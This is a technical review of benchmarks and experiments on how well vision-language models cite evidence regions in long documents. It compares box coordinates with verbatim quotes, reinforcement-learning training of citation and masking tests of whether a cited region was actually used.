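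Relevance is arguably the better criterion for a reader who wants to check an answer, since it gives credit for a copy that the annotation missed. But it is less exact, because the judge's instructions allow a grade of either 3 or 4 for a crop that is slightly off-centre or includes a little extra content. The pass mark lies between those grades, so crops with the same small flaw can pass on one question and fail on another.

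Another weakness is that the recall condition does not penalize extra boxes. A model that cited every element in a document would pass nearly every question it answered correctly, but the reader would still have to search the whole document. Ma and colleagues report precision separately. For Gemini 3 Flash it was 33.7 percent, so on average only about a third of its boxes matched any annotated evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 59.9 percent.

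### Results for 20 models

The table shows overall results for eleven of the models. All figures are percentages, and the average answer and relevance grades are percentages of 5. Page recall measures what share of the pages with crucial evidence the model cited.

| Model | Answer grade | Page recall | Recall | Relevance grade | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
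| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 75.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 64.4 | 28.5 | 54.9 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 18.2 | 56.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 69.8 | 49.1 | 11.6 | 35.0 | 20.2 |
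| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 76.5 | 45.3 | 5.4 | 24.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 |

Answer quality is a poor predictor of citation quality. Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same answer grade, but their SAA scores differ by 58.5 points. GPT-5.4 has the highest answer grade of the 20 models but ranks third on SAA.

GPT-5.4's answer grade of 87.1 is an average grade, not the share of its answers that were correct. It corresponds to 4.355 out of 5, which the model could reach with only 4s and 5s or with many 5s and some much lower grades. The 28-point gap between this grade and the model's SAA of 59.0 therefore doesn't show that 28 percent of its answers were correct but badly cited.

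The average grade still limits the possible share of correct answers with failing evidence. Let *a* be the share of answers graded 4 or higher. If grades are whole numbers, the remaining answers received at most 3, so the average is at most 5*a* + 3(1 − *a*). GPT-5.4's average of 4.355 therefore means *a* is between 67.8 and 100 percent. The share of correct answers with failing evidence is 1 − SAA/*a*, which is between 13 and 41 percent for GPT-5.4. The same method gives between 0 and 24 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 73 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Liu and colleagues later measured this share directly for six open models and found it to be between 82 and 97 percent.

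Ma and colleagues write that questions with evidence in several documents consistently produce the lowest SAA, which is true of 15 of the 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 71.6 on these questions, compared with 76.0 on single documents and 79.7 when only one of several documents contained the evidence. Its recall fell more sharply, from 68.9 percent on single documents to 55.3 percent when the evidence was in several. Gemma-4-31B, however, did slightly better with evidence in several documents than with evidence in one.

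### Wrong pages, wrong elements and imprecise boxes

The stronger models usually cite the right page. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a page recall of 90.3 percent but an element recall of only 27.4 percent, so most of its localization errors were within the page. Open models also missed many of the right pages, with page recall between 16.9 and 60.7 percent, partly because they sometimes cited nothing. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had the lowest page recall, and in the rerun by Liu and colleagues it produced a readable box in only a third of its responses.

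To find out whether SAA mainly penalizes careless drawing, Ma and colleagues sorted the failed responses into four groups. The first consists of answers graded below 4. The other three contain correct answers:

- **Wrong page:** the cited boxes are on the wrong page, or there are no boxes.
- **Wrong element:** the page is right, but no box comes close to a crucial element. The best IoU is below 0.3, and less than half of the smaller box lies inside the other.
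- **Imprecise boundary:** a box overlaps a crucial element by more than that, but the response still fails.

Depending on the model, 34.8 to 51.7 percent of the failures cited the wrong page or the wrong element, and 1.0 to 5.0 percent had imprecise boundaries. The rest were wrong answers. Imprecise boundaries therefore account for at most about 13 percent of the failures with a correct answer. The true share of badly drawn boundaries is probably lower, because this category also includes responses that located one crucial element well and missed another.

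These ranges probably don't cover all 20 models. Qwen3.6-Plus's answer grade implies that at least 57 percent of its failures had a correct answer, slightly more than the breakdown's two upper limits combined. For such a model, bad evidence caused failures even more often than the published ranges suggest.

The breakdown is also less informative about the cause of the errors than it seems. Ma and colleagues interpret the wrong-element group as cases in which the model chose the wrong evidence, but a model that has found the right table can also miss it completely by giving the wrong coordinates, for example by imitating the prompt's sample answer, whose axes are probably swapped. In one response they show, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but cited crops that were blank or incomplete. The model cannot have mistaken a blank area for the evidence, so a coordinate error is more likely. Both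 kinds of error give the reader a useless citation, but they need different remedies.

### Document and question types

Academic and technical documents were the easiest to cite correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an SAA of 85.0 on them, while no model scored above 63.3 on documents from publishing and media. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to layout, since academic papers follow a standard structure, while magazines and newspapers mix text and images less predictably.

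Gemini 3.1 Pro's best question type was quantitative reasoning, where it scored 82.6. "Multimodal parsing" was much harder for the models. In these questions, the model has to find a table or figure from a cue such as its background colour, then read its contents.

The explanations for these differences are plausible but untested. Because SAA also requires a correct answer, a low score can reflect hard questions rather than bad citations. With only 207 quantitative questions, the sampling error for Gemini's score is about 5 points in either direction.

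### The judge

Ma and colleagues compared the automatic judge with human experts on 200 responses each from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4, the experts gave an average relevance grade of 2.92 and the judge gave 3.08. For Gemini, the averages were 4.03 and 4.12. The answer grades differed by 0.02 for each model. A Friedman test, which checks whether some graders score the same items systematically higher than others, showed no significant difference.

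This shows that the judge is about as strict as the experts on average. SAA, however, depends on whether each grade is at least 4. Suppose an expert gives two citations grades of 5 and 3, and the judge gives them 3 and 5. The averages are identical, but the judge has reversed both decisions. A more useful check would report how often the expert and judge agreed on whether a response passed. It would also include weaker models, whose incomplete or misplaced crops may be harder to grade.

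The judge is also one of the 20 models in the audit, and it has the highest SAA of the open models. Its lead over Gemma-4-31B is only 2.3 points, so even a slight preference for its own responses could explain the order. On recall, which requires no judge, Gemma is ahead by 0.3 points. Such a preference can't explain the much larger gap between these two and the best proprietary models, since it would have narrowed that gap.

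### Unequal images

Part of that gap may come from differences in the input. Gemini models received the PDF file itself, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus received page images at 150 dots per inch. Most other models, including all the open ones, received images reduced to fit within 1024 by 1024 pixels. For a US letter page, that leaves about 39 percent of the pixels in the 150 dots per inch image. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. When they cut the pixel count for Qwen3-VL-235B by a further half, its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8.

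Two results suggest that image size is not the main reason for the gap. Seed2.0-Pro, a proprietary model, had the same size limit as the open models and reached an SAA of 44.1, almost twice the best open result. Qwen3.6-Plus received full-size images but scored only 17.5.

Gemini 3 Flash helped to assemble the benchmark's evidence packages, so the gold regions may reflect what a Gemini model tends to select as evidence. That could favour other Gemini models, which hold the top two places. The relevance condition reduces this advantage but doesn't affect the recall scores.

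### A second audit with human annotation

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also used a model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the questions for *DocScope*, but people supplied the answers and the evidence. The benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 documents averaging 51.3 pages. Thirteen annotators marked the relevant pages and regions for each question and wrote down the facts a reader should take from them. Two senior researchers outside the annotation team settled the remaining disagreements. A model under test has to return the pages, regions and facts along with its answer, except for 78 questions that the document cannot answer.

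GPT-5.5 judges whether the tested model's boxes cover each gold region, cover it imprecisely or miss it. Feng and colleagues report that its ratings agreed with human judgements significantly better than geometric measures did, which supports the use of a relevance judge in CiteVQA. They calculate region scores only on pages that the tested model identified correctly, so a wrong page isn't penalised twice.

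| Model | Answer accuracy | Page F1 | Strict region F1 | Consistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 84.0 | 44.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.8 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.4 |

On *DocScope*, GPT-5.4 was clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at locating regions, the reverse of the CiteVQA result. This is possibly because GPT-5.4 found fewer of the right pages, and the region score excludes the pages it missed. The source of the labels and the choice of judge may also matter, since Gemini 3 Flash helped build CiteVQA and a GPT model judges the regions in *DocScope*. Neither benchmark alone is enough to establish which model cites better.

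*DocScope* also reports the quality of the evidence behind correct answers. Readers can only work out a range for this from CiteVQA's published scores. Of GPT-5.4's correct answers, 29.1 percent had a complete evidence chain, 51.9 percent a partially reliable one and 19.0 percent a completely unreliable one. No other model had a higher share of complete chains.

The share of incomplete chains, 71 percent, is well above the maximum of 41 percent that CiteVQA's scores allow for GPT-5.4, probably mainly because Feng and colleagues set stricter requirements. They count a missing page, an imprecise region or a wrong fact as a break in the chain, and their questions average four gold regions. A model that located each of four regions correctly 73 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right on only about 28 percent of questions. The 19 percent of correct answers with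 completely unreliable chains are therefore the more worrying result, because they leave the reader with no dependable evidence.

### Graded scores and newer results

A pass rule treats a nearly perfect citation the same as a useless one if both fall below the threshold. *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark that scores evidence at the level of pixels, uses a graded measure called GROVE instead. It combines an answer score $S_a$, which is 0 or 1, with a score $S_m$ for the marked area:

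$$G=\sqrt{\max(S_a,\varepsilon)\cdot\max(S_m,\varepsilon)}$$

The constant ε prevents a zero for either the answer or the area from erasing all credit for the other. If ε is 0.01, a correct answer with an area score of 0.25 gets 0.5, and a wrong answer with a perfectly marked area gets 0.1. This makes small improvements visible, but the average is harder to interpret. A model could average about 0.5 by getting both the answer and the area right on half of the questions and both wrong on the rest, or by answering every question correctly with an area score of 0.25.

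*AttriSwarm* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) reports the most recent results on CiteVQA. They used 1,175 questions whose PDFs were still accessible and gave each model the ten pages that a search system ranked highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53.9 percent of the questions correctly and had a mean region IoU of 14.9 percent. GPT-5.1 answered 53.1 percent correctly and had a mean region IoU of 11.9 percent. Both models are older than CiteVQA, so the results don't show whether models released since May 2026 cite more accurately.

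The "joint attribution score" in *AttriSwarm* multiplies a question's page F1 by its region IoU. It is not comparable with SAA because it leaves out the answer, so a wrong answer with good boxes gets full credit. It also compares the boxes with all the annotated evidence, so a model loses points if it cites only the crucial elements. On this measure, Claude scored 12.2 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 9.4 percent.

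Zhao and colleagues also tested a system in which one copy of the model splits the question into smaller searches and other copies examine the retrieved pages one at a time. The first copy then writes the answer from the regions they return. This raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 66.3 percent and its region IoU to 16.2 percent. Claude's accuracy also rose, to 62.5 percent, but its region IoU fell to 8.1 percent.

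## Experiments that change how the model states its evidence

The audits don't show whether a model that drew a wrong box failed to find the evidence or found it but wrote the wrong coordinates. One way to find out is to ask for the evidence in a different form while keeping the model, pages and question the same.

De Grandis and colleagues tried a mild version of this on the single pages of DocAttriBench, varying the rest of the task while always having the models write coordinates. Qwen3-VL-2B averaged a box F1 of 7.9 when it had to write both an answer and a box, and 25.3 when it wrote only the box. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 14.9 to 21.1, and to 29.1 when the prompt included the reference answer. Since the pages were identical, some of the errors came from having to write the answer as well.

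In July 2026, Liu and colleagues tested replacing box coordinates with verbatim quotes. They gave six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, the 719 CiteVQA questions whose evidence they had verified. Each question comes with one document, with a median length of 34 pages and a maximum of 182. Each model answered every question twice from the same page images, first with CiteVQA's own prompt, which asks for boxes, and then with a prompt that asks for quotes.

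### From a quote to a region

The prompt for the second run appears in the public description of a model that Liu and colleagues later trained, by Ryenhails, in *quote-and-retrieve-8b-grpo*. It asks the model to copy a sentence, table row, table cell, caption or note for every piece of evidence. For the three-page invoice, a response might look like this:

```
{"answer": "The invoice total is €4,180.00.",
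 "evidence": [{"page": 2, "quote": "Total €4,180.00"}]}
```

Pages count from 0 in this format, so page 2 is the third page. Other software then turns each quote into a region:

1. The parser MinerU cuts every page into blocks. The median document has 388 of them.
2. An embedding model converts an image of each block into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same with the text of each quote.
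3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between each quote and every block in the document. It ignores the page number in the response, because the models' page numbers were unreliable.
4. It assigns the quotes to blocks, with at most one quote per block, so that the sum of the similarities is as high as possible. The assigned block's page and box become the citation.

If $S_{j\ell}$ is the similarity between quote *j* and block *ℓ*, the last step finds the assignment

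$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_{j,\pi(j)}$$

where *m* is the number of quotes and π never sends two quotes to the same block.

This restriction can make the software cite a different region from the one the model copied. Suppose the model quotes both the tax row and the total row of the table on page 3. The tax row has a similarity of 0.60 with the table and 0.35 with the summary line on page 1. For the total row, these similarities are 0.62 and 0.58. Both quotes match the table best, but only one can be assigned to it. Assigning the total row to the table and the tax row to the summary line gives a combined similarity of 0.97, while the reverse gives 1.18. The software therefore cites the summary line for the total. That line supports the answer, but the model copied the figure from the table.

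### Results with boxes and with quotes

Liu and colleagues define the attribution hallucination (AH) rate as the share of correct answers whose evidence fails CiteVQA's pass rule:

$$\mathrm{AH}=P(\mathrm{SAA}=0\mid \mathrm{Ans}\ge 4)$$

A correct answer without any citation also counts as a hallucination, so the rate combines wrong citations with missing ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the answers and the evidence. All figures in the table are percentages.

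| Model | Recall, boxes | Recall, quotes | AH, boxes | AH, quotes | Answer grade, boxes | Answer grade, quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 39.9 | 97.0 | 41.2 | 59.6 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 34.9 | 92.1 | 47.0 | 61.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 | 25.9 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 46.9 | 82.1 | 40.5 | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 29.9 | 95.9 | 48.0 | 39.5 | 37.2 |
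| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 44.5 | 87.1 | 38.6 | 78.7 | 77.0 |

When models cited evidence with boxes, none found more than 8.1 percent of the crucial evidence, and between 82.1 and 97.0 percent of correct answers had failing evidence (the AH rate). When they cited it with quotes, they found between 25.9 and 46.9 percent of the crucial evidence, and the AH rate fell to between 38.6 and 65.4 percent. The rate fell about as much on questions that a model answered correctly in both runs, so the drop doesn't come from comparing different sets of correct answers.

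Answer grades changed little, except for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its grade fell most on quantitative questions, by 16.7 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the prompts. They say the model imitated a worked calculation in CiteVQA's prompt, while the quote format led it to write only the answer.

Missing boxes explain only a small part of the gap in recall between boxes and quotes. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote a readable box in 33.1 percent of its responses and a readable quote in 75.8 percent. A response without a citation has a recall of zero, so dividing the overall recall by these shares gives the recall of the responses that do cite something. That recall is about 4 percent with boxes and 46 percent with quotes.

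By contrast, only 49.2 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's responses contained a readable quote, but those responses had a recall of about 51 percent, higher than the corresponding figure for Qwen3-VL-30B. A rough calculation from its scores suggests that 40 to 60 percent of its correct answers had no quote. Its AH rate of 65.4 percent therefore mostly reflects missing citations, which mislead a reader less than wrong ones.

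Quotes have almost no advantage for figures. With quotes, Qwen3.5-27B's recall rose from 5.7 to 43.8 percent for text, but only from 11.3 to 12.7 percent for figures. A model can quote a figure only through its caption or other nearby text. The set has 71 crucial figure elements, so the exact percentages for figures are uncertain.

### Why so few boxes are near misses

Ma and colleagues found that imprecise boundaries account for at most 5 percent of CiteVQA failures, and concluded that models cite the wrong evidence. This seems to conflict with the quote experiment, in which the same kinds of model often identified the right evidence. Recall at different overlap thresholds helps explain both results. The first column of figures gives the share of crucial evidence for which the model cited the right page. For the other columns, the citation must also reach the IoU shown.

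| Model and format | Right page | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, boxes | 30.7 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, quotes | 63.2 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, boxes | 45.5 | 22.0 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, quotes | 56.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| Highest possible with MinerU blocks | 100.0 | 95.2 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 86.4 |

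When Qwen3-VL-8B cited the right page, its boxes had an IoU below 0.1 with about four fifths of the evidence there. CiteVQA's failure breakdown counts boxes with so little overlap as citing the wrong element, even if the model chose the right paragraph but wrote the wrong coordinates for it.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about which programming tool a project used. In one run, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly and cited the right page, but drew two stacked boxes below the evidence. In the other run, it quoted the right passage, and the resulting box had an IoU of 0.98 with the gold region.

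Recall with quotes hardly depends on the IoU threshold because the boxes come from a parser. A quote matched to the right block gets that block's boundaries, and CiteVQA's gold regions also come from a version of MinerU. To check how much sharing a parser helped, Liu and colleagues repeated the matching with Docling, an independent parser. Recall at an IoU of 0.5 fell by 4 to 6 points, to 35.9 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 39.9 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, so most of the gain remained.

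### How fair the comparison with boxes was

The setup of the coordinate run probably made the boxes look worse than necessary. A model that miscounts pages fails with boxes even if its coordinates are right, while the quote software searches the whole document and corrects the page number. This may be one reason Qwen3-VL-8B cited the right page twice as often with quotes.

Liu and colleagues left the sample answer in CiteVQA's prompt unchanged, although it probably swaps x and y. A second CiteVQA prompt, used to collect evidence, lists y before x, which makes a mix-up more likely. Liu and colleagues describe the two stacked boxes from Qwen3-VL-8B as "template-like", so that model may have been imitating the sample. A third run with a corrected sample would have shown how much the original sample reduced recall.

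The coordinate run can also be checked against the scores Ma and colleagues first published for five of the six models on single documents.

| Model | Recall, first published | Recall, rerun | SAA, first published | SAA, rerun | SAA, quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 5.6 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 29.6 |
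| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.0 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 16.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.9 | 7.8 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 42.4 |

The two sets of scores were produced under different conditions. Ma and colleagues used all 987 questions, Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge and a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes outputs vary. Liu and colleagues used 719 questions, a Gemini judge and a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable next token. They also limited the two Qwen3-VL models to 1,536 output tokens, compared with 4,096 in the original audit. Those two models lost the largest share of their recall and SAA. Liu and colleagues inspected Qwen3-VL-30B's responses without boxes and found that few were truncated, although truncation would be an obvious explanation for the losses.

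The choice of baseline most affects the measured improvement in the weakest models. With quotes, Qwen3-VL-8B's SAA was sixteen times its rerun score but only about two and a half times its published score. For all five models, SAA with quotes was well above both the rerun and published scores with coordinates.

### Which part of the system finds the evidence

The quote run adds a parser, a search model and an assignment step, any of which could have raised recall independently of the model's quotes. Liu and colleagues tested this with three controls. The table gives recall at an IoU of 0.5 for all valid responses, so a few figures differ slightly from those above.

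| Model | Boxes as drawn | Boxes snapped to blocks | Search with question | Search with question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

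Snapping replaces each box with the MinerU block that overlaps it most on the cited page, or with the nearest block if none overlaps. For example, a box around one table row becomes a box around the whole table. Snapped boxes have the same clean boundaries as quotes, but recall stays between 5.0 and 23.5 percent. Boundaries are therefore only part of the problem, which agrees with CiteVQA's failure breakdown.

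In the second control, the software searches with the question alone and returns as many blocks as the model cited regions. Its recall is between 22.7 and 29.1 percent, far higher than any model achieved with boxes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the search model alone doesn't explain the improvement. This conclusion holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, whose quotes added 13 to 19 points to the control's recall. But the search model explains nearly all of the improvement for Qwen3.5-9B and for Gemma-3-12B, whose quotes added less than one point.

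Adding the model's own answer to the search raises recall to between 32.5 and 42.8 percent, which is better than using the model's quotes for three of the six models. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models express location information in the language they generate. But an answer would help to locate the evidence wherever it came from, because the two tend to share names, figures and phrases.

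Like the text search on BoundingDocs, this control can find a supporting region that the model never used, so its recall does not measure whether a citation is faithful. Searching with the reference answer, or with another model's correct answer, would show whether the model's own wording helps the search.

Quotes are somewhat better evidence that the model found the passage itself, since copying an unfamiliar sentence requires reading it. On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, searching with quotes reached a recall of 52.1 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for searching with the question and answer. The two searches also tend to succeed on different questions. Choosing the better one for each question gives an average recall of 51.9 percent, 11.1 points more than always searching with the question and answer. For comparison, Liu and colleagues chose between searching with the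 question alone and with the question and answer, which added only 2.4 points. This comparison is weak because both searches contain the question and are likely to return many of the same blocks.

Even an accurate quote can be a post-rationalization, though, because the format puts the answer before the evidence.

Many quotes were inaccurate. Depending on the model, only 14.9 to 40.0 percent matched the text of a single block exactly, and 39.4 to 57.2 percent matched one exactly or closely. Some of the rest ran across two blocks, while others were paraphrases or descriptions. When Liu and colleagues matched the quotes by shared words instead of embeddings, recall fell by 4 to 12 points, so the embedding search had been partly compensating for inexact quotes.

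### Signs that a model has located the evidence

The two runs are separate responses, so a good quote shows that the model can identify the evidence when asked for text, but does not show that it did so when it drew the wrong box. Some evidence does come from the coordinate run itself, where Qwen3-VL-30B, when it wrote no box, usually answered the question and then described the location in words, with page numbers, section titles or table names.

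Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, looked for the location of the evidence in the model's internal attention, the weight that text tokens give to each part of the image. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, and selected cases where the answer was wrong and the model's box had an IoU below 0.1 with the target. They then measured attention in each layer. On average, the true region received more attention than the boxed region in the middle layers, but less in the late layers, which produce the output.

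One would expect this pattern if the model located the target and then wrote the wrong coordinates. But attention to a region doesn't prove that the model used it, and the answers in these cases were wrong too.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers similar evidence from charts. It tested three models that failed to list the coordinates of data points correctly. Simple classifiers could still recover every point's position from the models' vision encoders, the components that process the image, so the models lost this information at a later stage. However, locating data points is easier than identifying which part of a page answers a question.

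There is also evidence that models often can't find the relevant part of an image. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's boxes covered the centre of the target on only 19 percent of V* questions with a coarse image and 46 percent with a finer one. Localization improved at about the same rate as recognition. If writing coordinates were the only obstacle, a sharper image should have made little difference.

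Resolution also matters on documents. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels, Qwen3-VL-235B's recall fell by more than half, but its answer grade fell by only 5.5 points. Poor coordinates are probably a major cause of wrong citations in these open models, but some errors start earlier, when the model reads the page.

However, models can locate evidence by writing box coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with a recall of 68.9 percent on CiteVQA's single-document questions, higher than any open model reached with quotes. Liu and colleagues infer that the open models lack training in writing coordinates.

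### Training a model to quote better evidence

Training a model to cite usually requires gold regions, which are expensive to collect for long documents. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B without them, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own responses. For each training question, the model writes eight responses. The software turns their quotes into regions, and a judge, Qwen3.5-9B, compares the answer with the reference and looks at crops of the regions. It gives grades from 0 to 5 for the correctness of the answer (*a*), the relevance of the evidence ($e_{\mathrm{rel}}$) and how much of the necessary information the evidence covers ($e_{\mathrm{cov}}$). The reward is

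$$r=\frac{a}{5}\cdot\frac{e_{\mathrm{rel}}+e_{\mathrm{cov}}}{10}$$

When the answer is graded 5 and the evidence 4 and 2, the reward is 0.6. With the same evidence, the reward falls to 0.36 if the answer is only partly correct and gets a 3, and to 0 if the answer is completely wrong. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then makes those that scored above the average of the eight responses more likely and the others less likely.

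The training set had 1,584 questions from LongDocURL. The reward used no region or page labels, but Liu and colleagues used page labels to select up to 30 pages around the evidence for each question. Training took about 85 hours of computing time on Nvidia H200 chips.

On the 719 test questions, SAA rose from 22.4 to 33.8 percent and recall from 39.9 to 51.3 percent. The AH rate fell from 41.2 to 28.4 percent. But the trained model also cited 4.6 regions per response on average, up from 2.1, and precision fell from 37.6 to 26.5 percent. The reward encourages this because it has no term for precision, which Ryenhails acknowledges.

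When Liu and colleagues counted only as many of the trained model's citations per question as the original model had given, its recall was about 31 percent, well below the original's 39.9 percent. Training therefore mostly taught the model to quote evidence it had previously left out, and did not make the individual citations more accurate.

It is less clear whether the additional regions help a reader. The share of passing responses still rose from 19.1 to 27.4 percent under a stricter rule that requires a relevance grade of at least 4 and ignores recall. The claim in Ryenhails that citing more cannot inflate this measure seems too strong. The judge grades all the crops together on whether they provide sufficient evidence, so an extra crop can raise the grade by supplying a missing fact. But the judge should also penalize irrelevant crops, so the improvement is some evidence that the additional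 citations are useful. All of these results come from a single training run on one model.

### Scanned pages and invented quotes

The quote method depends on the model reading the page well enough to copy from it, so poor scans are an important test, but few of the 719 questions involve them. Only 45 of the 440 documents lack a substantial text layer (text that software can extract directly) on more than three quarters of their pages. On the 82 questions about these documents, Qwen3-VL-8B's recall was 44.0 percent, compared with 41.0 percent on documents with text layers throughout. This is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues verified textual evidence by extracting the text under each gold region, which favours files with usable text layers. They say performance on heavily scanned collections is untested.

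A more serious weakness for readers is that the software always matches a quote to some block that resembles it, even if the model invented the quote. The resulting box looks as neat as a correct one. A model could avoid this matching by citing numbered marks drawn on the page, but it could still cite the wrong mark.

The similarity score partly predicts whether a citation matches crucial evidence. About 10 percent of the citations in the lowest-scoring fifth did, compared with 16 to 47 percent in the highest-scoring fifth, depending on the model. Keeping only the highest-scoring fifth of Qwen3.5-27B's citations raised their precision from 30.6 to 43.6 percent. A system could therefore withhold citations with low scores, but more than half of those it kept would still miss the crucial evidence.

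## Tests that hide the cited region

A citation may match the gold region exactly even though that region had no influence on the answer. A masking test checks for that influence by covering the cited region, asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. MAPPET covers every element in turn to choose a gold region, whereas this test covers only the region the tested model cited.

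### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and cites a region for each. The test uses only these 800 answers, because a change from one wrong answer to another is hard to interpret. When the tester covers the cited regions, 200 of the 800 answers become wrong, so the flip rate is 25 percent.

Some of those answers would have changed wherever the mask was, since a black rectangle can confuse a model even if it hides nothing relevant. The tester therefore asks each question a third time with a control mask, a rectangle of the same size somewhere else. This time 40 answers become wrong, or 5 percent. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two flip rates:

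$$\Delta=f_{\text{cited}}-f_{\text{control}}=0.25-0.05=0.20$$

Because each question gets both masks, the results can be paired:

| | Wrong with control mask | Correct with control mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with cited region covered | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Correct with cited region covered | 15 | 585 | 600 |
| Total | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Of the 800 answers, 25 fail under both masks and 585 survive both, so these don't affect the gap between the two failure rates. The other 190 fail under only one mask, 175 under one and 15 under the other. The gap is therefore (175 − 15)/800, or 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 17 to 23 points.

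The control also accounts for randomness. Many models don't give the same answer every time, and because the test starts from correct answers, random changes can only lower the score. When Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong.

A 20-point gap describes the set of answers as a whole. Perhaps 40 of the 200 answers that changed would have changed anyway, and it is impossible to tell from the counts which ones.

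### Necessary and sufficient regions

Covering a region tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the model can't give the same answer without it. Covering everything else tests whether the region is sufficient, meaning that the model still gives that answer when it sees only the region.

A region can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. On the three-page invoice, the table on page 3 is sufficient for the total but not necessary, because the model can still read the summary line on page 1. On an invoice without a printed total, the subtotal and the tax are each necessary but not sufficient on their own.

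*Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) reports a kind of sufficiency test on DocVQA. Qwen2.5-VL-3B first described in words how to find the answer on the page. Three encoders compared that description with the cells of a grid laid over the page, and software blacked out all but the best-matching 30 percent of the cells. The same model then answered from the remaining cells. In the best configuration, 74.5 percent of the answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 71.2 percent when the model saw the full page.

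The visible cells were therefore enough for most questions. But the experiment didn't compare them with randomly chosen cells, and its averages don't show whether the model answered the same questions correctly both times. Even a perfect result wouldn't show which part of the full page the model used the first time.

Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence from documents on whether models need a particular region to answer. They selected 98 facts whose key words or figures appeared in only one place in the document, gave each model six pages, and used a gray box to cover the lines that stated the fact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 84 percent of its correct answers and GPT-6.1 Sol lost 67 percent. Covering random lines with the same total area changed only 3.7 to 10.1 percent of correct answers, depending on the model. These models clearly take many answers from particular lines on the page.

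However, Yuan and colleagues chose those lines from annotations. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL for its own boxes, only 18 percent of the 99 readable ones overlapped any statement of the fact. Covering such a box mostly shows that it is in the wrong place. Masking a cited region can test whether the answer depends on it only if the model can draw its boxes reasonably well.

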